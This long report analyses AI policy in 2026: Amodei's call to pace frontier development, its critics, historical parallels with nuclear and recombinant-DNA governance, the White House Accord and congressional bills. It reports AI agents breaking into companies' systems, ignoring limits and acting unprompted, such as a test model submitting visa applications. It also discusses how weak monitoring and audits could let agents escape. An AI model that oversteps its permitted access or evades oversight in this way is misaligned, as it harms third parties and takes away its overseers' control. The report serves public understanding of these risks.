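| A lab holds back a finished model for months while rivals release theirs | Unlikely | Possible |
| Lawmakers exempt small companies from a safety bill | The lab loses interest in the bill | The lab still supports it |
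| The government, not the labs, chooses and pays the evaluators | The lab resists | The lab accepts |
| Rivals verifiably slow down | The lab uses the chance to pull ahead | The lab slows down too |

Amodei's follow-up essay in November sets out principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz lists as including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a limit would restrict Anthropic far more than a start-up nowhere near that point, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the charge. But a market leader can also gain from a limit that keeps companies in their current order. Hof, who is mildly sceptical of the warnings, wrote in September that he would believe in a change when he saw it.

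### Who should decide

Dave Karpf, who has analyzed technology executives' manifestos for years, thinks Amodei is sincere but that his sincerity doesn't matter much. Karpf argues that commercial pressure bends good intentions in predictable ways, so the AI industry should not design its own regulation. In his view, all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way.

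Karpf's best evidence in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) is Anthropic's share offering. The company was preparing to go public while talking of a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei was "very concerned about all this", in Karpf's words, but did not delay the offering. The same test is awkward for Karpf, who trusts Altman's sincerity much less than Amodei's, because Altman did postpone his company's offering.

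Karpf also doubts that METR can hold Anthropic to account. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Sacks similarly criticizes METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR admitted that it drafted parts of its Hugging Face report with future invitations in mind, which is the kind of pressure Karpf means, but it still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI.

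Amodei did not propose self-regulation as the final arrangement, so Karpf's argument is strongest against any interim arrangement before a law exists, and against letting Anthropic write that law. His argument does not show that companies should go faster in the meantime.

Sacks concludes from that period that the companies should control their own speed, while Karpf concludes that they can't be trusted to. Yet both cite Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who wants companies to face lawsuits for unsafe models. Liability appeals to Sacks because it needs no approval from officials, and to Karpf because the companies don't get to write the rules.

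### Losing the lead to China

Sacks also argues that restrictions on American labs help China. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its strong Kimi K3 model in July, he wrote that "permissionless innovation is how America won the internet" and that the country could win at AI in the same way while dealing with specific risks. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a response to Anthropic's June proposal, which would let the government block unsafe models and would tie fines to a company's global revenue.

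K3 is good evidence that the American lead is small, but not that regulation shrank it, because Congress had not created any such approval process when K3 came out. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus makes the same point about an earlier Chinese advance and suggests that the United States at least consider working with China. Still, future restrictions have greater drawbacks when the lead is small, as Amodei concedes.

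The argument also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to control it. If nobody can, winning the race would not protect Americans. LeCun and people who think alignment is nearly solved could worry about losing to China without contradicting themselves. For anyone who sees a serious chance of losing control, a lead is valuable mainly because it allows time for safety work, which is how Amodei wants to use it.

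This objection is also hard to reconcile with the dare of 12 September. If a thin lead makes it dangerous for the government to slow the labs, it should also be dangerous for OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. Sacks could reply that he wants a company to slow down only as far as its own product requires, and the Bloomberg interview suggests that this is his view. But if several leading products need more safety work at once, the effect on the race is the same.

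### Attention for present harms

Jones writes that people may come to see talk of extinction as a way to mask everyday harms such as copyright theft. The argument makes most sense when applied to politicians, because time spent on superintelligence leaves a committee less time for lost jobs, surveillance and companies that guard their systems badly. Marcus adds that a decade of such talk has made the frontier companies richer and more powerful, and that this concentration of power is itself a serious danger.

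In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. That counts against the claim that fear of extinction crowds out the public's other fears, but the experiments didn't measure how legislators divide their time or what newspapers leave out.

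Some remedies would address both present harms and the risk of extinction. An evaluator who finds a leaky sandbox has found a present security failure, whether or not AI threatens extinction. Amodei's essay also lists cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks. But evaluators inside Anthropic would not help an illustrator whose work a company has copied or a clerk who has lost a job to AI, so it is fair to complain that the September proposals left such harms out.

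The warnings may also do direct harm. Forlini cites a Financial Times report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. LeCun treats such distress as a product of "paranoia", though it would be just as understandable if the fears were justified.

### Those who want to stop

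Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks Amodei asks for too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to secure an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, he would go as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down too.

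Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long safety work will take. He thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence gives this view some support, although nobody can say how long finding one will take. LeCun and Lifland cannot both be right about the danger. Lifland responds to the fear of losing to China by arguing that a pause might make a deal with China possible. No government has tried a pause, so there is no evidence either way.

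Others had asked for a halt before Amodei wrote anything. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, Berkowitz reports. Coxon, who had raised the idea of a temporary ban, was willing to let Anthropic and OpenAI start with their own agreement. He objected more to their being in charge of the whole process than to their taking the first step.

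In his November essay, which Lifland quotes, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he says, "we would stop". Davila Montenegro wants forecasters to say which observations would change their minds. The same standard suits Anthropic's promise, because outsiders could hold the company to it only if it said in advance what finding would make it stop.

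## Reuters' comparison with the atomic bomb, 19 September

Reuters published *Ten days that changed the course of AI* a week after Amodei's essay. Its comparison with the atomic bomb is one sentence, in which Bensinger and Seetharaman wrote that humanity had not "grappled so seriously with its own demise" since the bomb's invention. They attributed this view to unnamed "AI safety advocates and researchers". The comparison is about how worried people are, and neither the reporters nor their sources claimed there that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. However, the reporters made a bolder claim without attributing it to anyone when they wrote that the labs' creations "threatened to break humanity itself".

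Hashim and colleagues cite a poll from that week in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". But in October they reported that fewer than 0.5% of respondents to a New York Times/Siena poll had named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. The Reuters sentence also leaves out most of the Cold War. About a million people marched in New York against the nuclear arms race in June 1982, so "not since the 1980s" would be easier to defend.

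Reuters supported the comparison with a remark Altman made at a lunch in New York in December 2025. David Remnick, the editor of the New Yorker, had asked him whether he felt like J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the development of the bomb. Reuters presented Altman's answer as a reflection on "the parallels" and quoted him on AI's effect on human history and on his sense of responsibility. *Enterprise Will Be a Top OpenAI Priority In 2026* (Kantrowitz, 2025) gives a fuller version from people who knew what he had said. Altman said that the United States dropped the bomb soon after developing it, whereas AI would change history over a longer period. He also insisted that he was not alarmed, as he might have been if he were working on a nuclear weapon. Reuters' version omits that part, which makes Altman sound closer to Oppenheimer than he meant to.

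Altman's later remarks also do little to support the comparison. In July 2026 he told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the point at which technological change escapes human control, and that he had been waiting for this his whole life (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026). In September he talked about the strain of running OpenAI and concluded, "You get used to anything" (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026).

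### Warnings from insiders

The comparison holds best for the warnings. On 11 June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, sent the government a secret report, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They described themselves in it as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger". They had helped to build the bomb quickly because they feared that Germany would get one first, but the work went on after Germany surrendered. Coxon described much the same motive at Anthropic, where people raced because they trusted nobody else.

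The scientists asked the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. They expected that without an international agreement there would be an arms race, and that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. Their warning did not change the decision, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima eight weeks later. The arms race they predicted followed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

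Almost nobody could read the Franck committee's warning at the time. There were six copies, and officials blacked out some sentences. The historian Alex Wellerstein discusses on his blog, Nuclear Secrecy, how such a document became public. Coxon reached a very large audience within two days, which put pressure on companies and politicians that the committee could not have applied.

But the committee had better evidence. It described a future bomb with 20 kg of active material, of which 6%, or 1.2 kg, would undergo fission. Each kilogram that does so releases about as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT, so the explosion would equal about

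1.2 × 17,000 ≈ 20,000 tons of TNT.

The report said such a bomb could destroy about three square miles of a city. The Hiroshima bomb was slightly weaker and burned out more than four square miles. Physicists could therefore estimate the damage fairly well before anyone had tested a bomb. Hubinger's 10% figure is not based on a comparable calculation.

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* of July 1955 resembles the AI warnings more closely, because it also warns of human extinction. Russell and Einstein (1955), with nine other scientists and scholars, wrote that no expert called the worst outcome certain, but that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". Marks said the same about senior staff at Anthropic. By 1955, however, dust from an American hydrogen bomb test had injured Japanese fishermen far from the explosion, so people could see how the feared disaster might happen. The AI break-ins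 of 2026 showed agents ignoring limits, but not how they could kill everyone.

One of the eleven signatories, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, when it became clear that Germany was not close to a bomb. He is probably a better historical counterpart to Coxon than Oppenheimer is to Altman. Rotblat later spent decades working for disarmament through Pugwash, an organisation that grew out of a 1957 conference the manifesto inspired.

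### Why international control failed in 1946

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals to control the atomic bomb made between July 1944 and June 1946, two of them before the first nuclear test. The best known is the Baruch Plan, which the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would have controlled the dangerous stages of nuclear work, from mining onwards, and inspected the rest.

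Baruch took most of this from a government report of that March, which had avoided enforcement. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he added specific penalties and wanted a simple majority to be able to impose them, without the veto that the great powers have in the Security Council. The United States would keep its bombs until the authority could ensure that no other country could build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Moscow proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons first.

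The two sides could not agree on who would give something up first. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its atomic programme while its main rival still had bombs. It refused to surrender its veto and abstained when the UN's atomic commission approved the plan on 31 December 1946. The US Department of Energy says the plan was a "dead letter" by early 1947. Both countries had continued their atomic programmes during the negotiations.

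Amodei's plan for China has a similar weakness because it combines a speed limit with export controls. But Amodei asks for much less than Baruch did, since China could go on developing AI.

Broad support for an idea also doesn't reliably predict whether anyone will act on it. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that support for radical schemes of control "can be tenuous and cynical" in the abstract of their paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023). The same may be true of the support in the posts of 12 September, because Musk and Hassabis could endorse pacing without committing their companies to anything.

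Governments in 1946 had one strong advantage in seeking an agreement, because the world had just seen two cities destroyed, so the comparison misleads if it suggests that theirs was the harder case. An extract in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may not do such visible harm before governments try to control them. Hiroshima did not lead to an agreement within two years, so the Hugging Face attack is unlikely to do so.

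Later efforts went better, partly because they were more modest. The blogger Signore Galilei notes in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) that a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, and argues that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, points to the SALT missile talks as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate. Those talks produced an agreement in 1972, 26 years after Baruch's speech, which would be too slow for anyone who expects recursive self-improvement by 2028.

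### What inspectors could count

Franck and colleagues suggested two ways to check an agreement. Inspectors could ration uranium ore at the mines, or let countries produce as much as they liked and keep exact accounts of each pound. Nuclear inspectors still use the second method. For any plant they calculate

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 1,000 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and has 1,025 kg left, then 25 kg is missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats that amount as enough for a bomb. This accounting works because the same uranium can't be in two places at once, although measurement errors can hide small thefts at big plants.

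Someone can steal a trained model by copying its file. The original stays in place, so the same calculation would come to zero after the theft.

| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Trained models | Training methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a thief take it and leave the original behind? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do you need a large, rare facility to make it? | Yes | Yes | To train one, but not to copy one | No |
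| What distinguishes peaceful from dangerous use? | Mainly the level of enrichment | What the chips are running | What the model can do and how it behaves | What people build with them |

Chips are the best substitute for uranium, since few companies can make the most advanced ones and inspectors could count them, though a count has the same blind spot as a satellite image of a data centre. In November, Pachocki suggested a way to measure the models themselves, as Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reported. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If it gives the N correct next tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

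(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each of them 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so an agreement could ban models with a perplexity below a set limit. Negotiators would at least have a number to bargain over, as they did with missile launchers. But inspectors could apply the limit only to models they knew about, and reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

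The 1945 report predicted that its accounts would become harder to keep once people could use a pound of fissile material repeatedly to produce more from thorium. AI models that help to train their successors raise a similar problem.

### Who owns it

The US government owned the bomb, and in 1946 Congress also made it the owner of all fissile material in the country. Diplomats could therefore offer to give up what their own governments owned. Private companies own the leading AI models, and most of these companies are trying to attract or keep investors. Before an American president could promise Beijing to slow AI development, the government would need a way to make Anthropic and its rivals slow down.

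The incentives also differ, because a company loses sales if it delays a better model, whereas a government saves money by building fewer missiles. Franck and colleagues faced a version of this problem, because they expected Congress and the public to want a return on the money spent. They answered that the plants could produce electricity in peacetime. AI companies could likewise use their data centres during a slowdown to run existing models for customers, though this might not satisfy investors who paid for rapid growth.

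Private ownership helps regulators because they can take AI labs to court, which nobody could have done to the Soviet Union over its bomb programme. California, for example, can sue OpenAI and ask a judge to order changes to how the company tests its models.

### The biologists at Asilomar

Biologists in the 1970s came closer than the physicists to what Amodei is asking for. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, which they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium, but held back when colleagues objected that the bacterium might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics.

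About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants.

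Several things made this restraint easier than a slowdown in AI. The pause lasted only about seven months and covered a few kinds of experiment, so the scientists had plenty of other work. Most worked at universities on public money, so funders could enforce the rules. A scientist who ran a forbidden experiment could get credit for it only by publishing it. There was hardly any business to lose, because Genentech, the first big company in the field, was not founded until the following year. Biologists also knew how to make organisms less likely to escape, whereas Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

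AI companies do their most important work in private and sell the results. Nobody has as much power over them as grant-givers had over university laboratories. Chipmakers and cloud providers come closest, but they earn more when the labs train more.

Asilomar is still a good precedent for a narrower measure, pausing risky experiments until safeguards are in place. OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly what Berg's group had asked for when they suspended hacking tests in the summer until they had better sandboxes and monitoring. Recombinant DNA later proved much less dangerous than the biologists had feared, and regulators relaxed the rules. That may encourage people who think the AI warnings are exaggerated, but it also suggests that a short, limited pause need not set a field back very much.

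### How well Reuters explains the ten days

Bensinger and Seetharaman claim that OpenAI's press conference on 3 September started a "chain of events" that ended with the company heads asking for slower development, and that Coxon's resignation was the "turning point".

The claim about the press conference is weak. The heads of several companies had already published competing proposals for AI policy in July, including Hassabis on 14 July and Amodei on 27 July, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). More than 1,100 lab employees then asked for a way to slow down. In September, Amodei gave faster progress and the Hugging Face attack as his reasons. Franzen's report on the essay, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (2026), focuses on that attack. Coxon said that no single breakthrough had made him leave. Astra may have added to the alarm, but each man's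 account makes sense without it.

Reuters' claim about Coxon is better supported if "turning point" refers to public attention. Fortune (2026) called his warning the first about AI to have "truly gone mainstream", and *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) also treated his resignation as central. The resignation is less convincing as an explanation of what the labs wanted, because Pachocki had already called racing ahead at all costs "absurd" and hoped for a slowdown, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Three of the labs were also in talks by then. Coxon probably had more effect on when the company heads spoke and how many people listened than on what they said.

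The article also omits some important qualifications. It gives Hubinger's odds of extinction without the ten-year limit. It says OpenAI's concerns were not enough to delay Astra's "immediate release", but OpenAI had held the model back to add safeguards and first gave it to a limited group. It also says both OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to sell shares as soon as the coming months, although Altman had ruled out a 2026 offering a week earlier. But Reuters did its own reporting, speaking to employees at both labs and to Joe Benton, who had by then quit Anthropic too. Benton said there was "no way to oversee them at the scale at which we're training them".

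Other outlets explained the same events differently. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described the companies as unable to slow down safely alone and wanting someone else to restrain them all. Berkowitz put more weight on politics, noting that data centres were unpopular and elections were 51 days away, and suggested that the company heads were trying to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Ynet's *AI races ahead as even its creators warn of existential risks* stressed that the labs were releasing new agents while warning about them. These explanations are compatible with one another, and each accounts for something that Reuters' chain of events does not.

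The choice of starting date also affects what the story is about. On 3 September, the day of the Astra briefing, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence (Euronews, 2026), so that date could equally open a story about Congress. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) begins with the July attack and leaves out the Astra launch. It also includes Google's disclosure on 18 September, the day before the Reuters article, that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May. Reuters' passage on the break-ins named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

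## The US government's response, September to December

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump published six posts about AI on Truth Social, his social network. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and wrote that the idea of AI destroying the world was "even wilder" than the investigations into his links with Russia. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he also complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

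The same day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang during Huang's live interview at a technology conference in Los Angeles and assured the audience over a loudspeaker that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu argues in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) that Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and the warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history. Trump was also partly repeating his adviser David Sacks, who had suggested with his podcast co-hosts the week before that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop". The one policy argument in his posts was that a slowdown would waste the American lead over China. On 21 September he was still dismissing the warnings and promising to go faster, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

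### What the government was already doing

Trump's administration had been more cautious than his posts suggested. On 2 June he had signed an executive order creating a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Officials spent two months working out the details and presented them to the leading companies at the White House on 4 August. The companies agreed, but the administration did not plan to publish the framework, so the public could not learn which models it covered or what thresholds applied (Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

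In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework's text. The administration was still refusing in early November, according to the technology news site The Information.

The government had also shown that it could stop a release without any such framework. On 12 June, three months before Trump called the danger a hoax, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals. This was a stronger step against a frontier lab than anything the administration did in the autumn. The models returned on 1 July, and OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October the legal site Lawfare described the result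 as a "de facto" licensing system.

### The Accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump met the heads of the main AI companies at the White House and signed a document with six of them. He published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

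Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four "layers" that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training as well as after release. They should cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and should ensure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
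2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company deals with what they find.

Publicly traded American companies already handle their accounts in much this way. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers must assess their financial controls, larger companies need an outside auditor's opinion on those controls, and independent directors oversee the auditor. The Accord has no inspectors or penalties, however, whereas a national board inspects company auditors, and a chief executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. Accountants also have detailed rules for deciding whether a set of books is right,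 and nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether a model is aligned.

The wording of the third layer is also weak. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the text, under which the auditor is to assess whether controls "are operating as intended". Controls can meet this standard and still be inadequate. If a company's only safeguard were a nightly scan of its agents' messages, an auditor could truthfully report that the scan ran every night, although agents might escape and attack someone in an afternoon.

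The Accord could help in cases like OpenAI's missed warning of 27 June, when the alert worked but staff let the test go on. An auditor who looked only at the alert would have found nothing wrong. An internal team with authority to insist on a remedy, as the second layer requires, might have stopped the tests before the attack on Hugging Face. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins, so the lack of such authority seems to have been a problem.

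The signatories set no deadline for these commitments and gave nobody the power to stop a release. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". He told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misused them (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). His answer addresses criminals who use AI, but not an agent that breaks into a company by itself, as described in the first layer.

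### The Accord and Amodei's essay

Amodei had asked for evaluators inside the companies as a first step, and for common standards and speed limits among labs in democratic countries as a second. The Accord contains a weaker version of the first step and about half of the second.

| | Amodei's essay | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks from outside | Evaluators such as METR, based inside the company | An independent auditor or evaluator |
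| Access | Continuous, like an employee's | Not specified |
| What they check | Safety commitments, incidents, how training affects alignment | Whether controls operate as intended |
| Publication | Evaluators publish without the company's editorial control | Not required |
| Common standards | Agreed between labs, later required by law | Regular meetings to set standards; a law "may eventually" make sense |
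| Limits on the speed of progress | Yes | None |
| Certification before a dangerous model ships | Yes | None |
| Antitrust protection | A narrow waiver | None |

On 29 September the companies went beyond Amodei's proposal in two respects, by accepting an internal checking team and a board committee, neither of which was central to his plan. The Accord also brought in Meta and Nvidia, whose heads, Zuckerberg and Huang, had argued against a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier. The two men could sign without changing their minds because the text does not mention slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so the third layer added little for them.

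Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Microsoft's absence is a little odd, since Nadella had praised the idea of embedded evaluators on 13 September and the company had just published its own draft rules for models. It matters more for the models Microsoft trains itself than for the OpenAI models it sells, which OpenAI has promised to monitor.

The regular meetings carry some legal risk. A president's signature does not exempt competitors from antitrust law, and subscribers had already sued four of the six signatories over an alleged agreement to slow down.

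The participants described the Accord differently. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Duball quotes Zuckerberg using the same words. Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, considered the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that left questions open (2026, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the broadcaster NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change to the race itself would reduce the danger.

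### "Super intelligence" as the official word for AI

Also on 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, reports and websites. He had complained that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. In the order, he justified the change by claiming that AI's growing abilities represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". He also asked Congress to write the new term into law.

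The Accord uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). This makes the debate harder to follow, because researchers use the word in a much narrower sense. If Congress adopted Trump's definition, a proposal to ban superintelligence could appear to cover every chatbot and spam filter.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names its heads as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Clayton is the chair, and Ferguson is one of three vice chairs. In Trump's first term Clayton ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the accounting rules that the Accord resembles. Ferguson had already questioned the labs'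 motives for seeking an antitrust exemption, so they could not count on his support.

An accident at Anthropic prompted the task force's first official action. A model that the company was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). By 15 October the task force had adopted a charter (Gold, 2026, in *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It told the labs to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a 120-day limit, which would end in mid-February 2027 if it began with the charter.

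This was a change from the summer, when OpenAI waited weeks to admit some break-ins and was not required to tell Washington. Its value depends on enforcement, and the Accord gives Trump's officials no way to penalize a company that stays silent, though they could threaten export controls again.

The companies finally accepted dates at a meeting with the task force on 3 December, more than nine weeks after signing. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

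| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The companies had 28 days to hire an auditor. They may hire one a month before they have any minimum standards for the auditor to check, and the auditor's report has no deadline. The last item is only an aim. Still, these are the first promises since the essay with deadlines that an outsider can check. If a company has to name its auditor, anyone will be able to see on 1 January whether it kept its promise to hire one.

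### What changed in November

In early November Trump said he did not "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" which needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

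The president's tone had changed a good deal since September. He now thought AI had bad elements to manage, and he no longer treated every warning as a hoax. His position on regulation had hardly changed, because in September he had already rejected any rule that might slow American companies. The autumn's policy changes were a task force, a demand for incident reports and dates for voluntary promises, none of which limits how fast a company may train a stronger model.

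### Public opinion before and after Coxon's resignation

Many Americans were worried about AI well before September 2026. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In spring 2025 Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults to choose between keeping rules for safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. In that poll, 80% chose keeping the rules and 9% chose faster development.

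In a poll taken after Coxon's resignation and cited by Hashim and colleagues, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. That is 17 points more than YouGov's figure, but the whole difference can't be credited to Coxon, because the polls were more than three years apart and asked different questions. A person may see a moderate risk without being especially concerned about it. To isolate his effect, a pollster would have had to ask the same question in August and again in late September.

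The Gallup result has a similar limit, because the question mentioned no drawback to choosing safety except slower progress. If it had also mentioned losing the lead to China, which is Trump's main argument, fewer people might have chosen rules. People's opinions also do not always decide their votes, as the New York Times/Siena poll in October had shown.

### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties had campaigned on jobs lost to AI, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These issues have little to do with the risk of human extinction from AI. WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and with subpoenas that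 could force companies to hand over documents they have kept private.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published by the AI news site Transformer, found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while those that favoured safety rules did well. But the swing to the Democrats was so strong that a group could do well simply by backing them. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

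### Three bills and their effect on speed

Congress achieved little before the election. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by the House's AI task force, and that agreement was "elusive". On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most drastic bill, a ban on superintelligence, but it was never likely to pass a Congress controlled by Trump's party.

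By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three other major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its own rules.

| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | What distinguishes it | What it would do about pace |
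|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Only block particular models |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before an advanced model's release | Delay releases, while companies could go on training |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for a model's unintended actions against others | Let the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

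The SAFE AI Act is the closest of the three to Amodei's essay and the only one that deals directly with pacing. Its evaluators would work for the government, which addresses the objection that a company can send its evaluators away. Its liability clause might appeal to Sacks, who prefers liability to licences. The clause would fit a case like Hugging Face well, since OpenAI did not intend the attack and Hugging Face was a third party.

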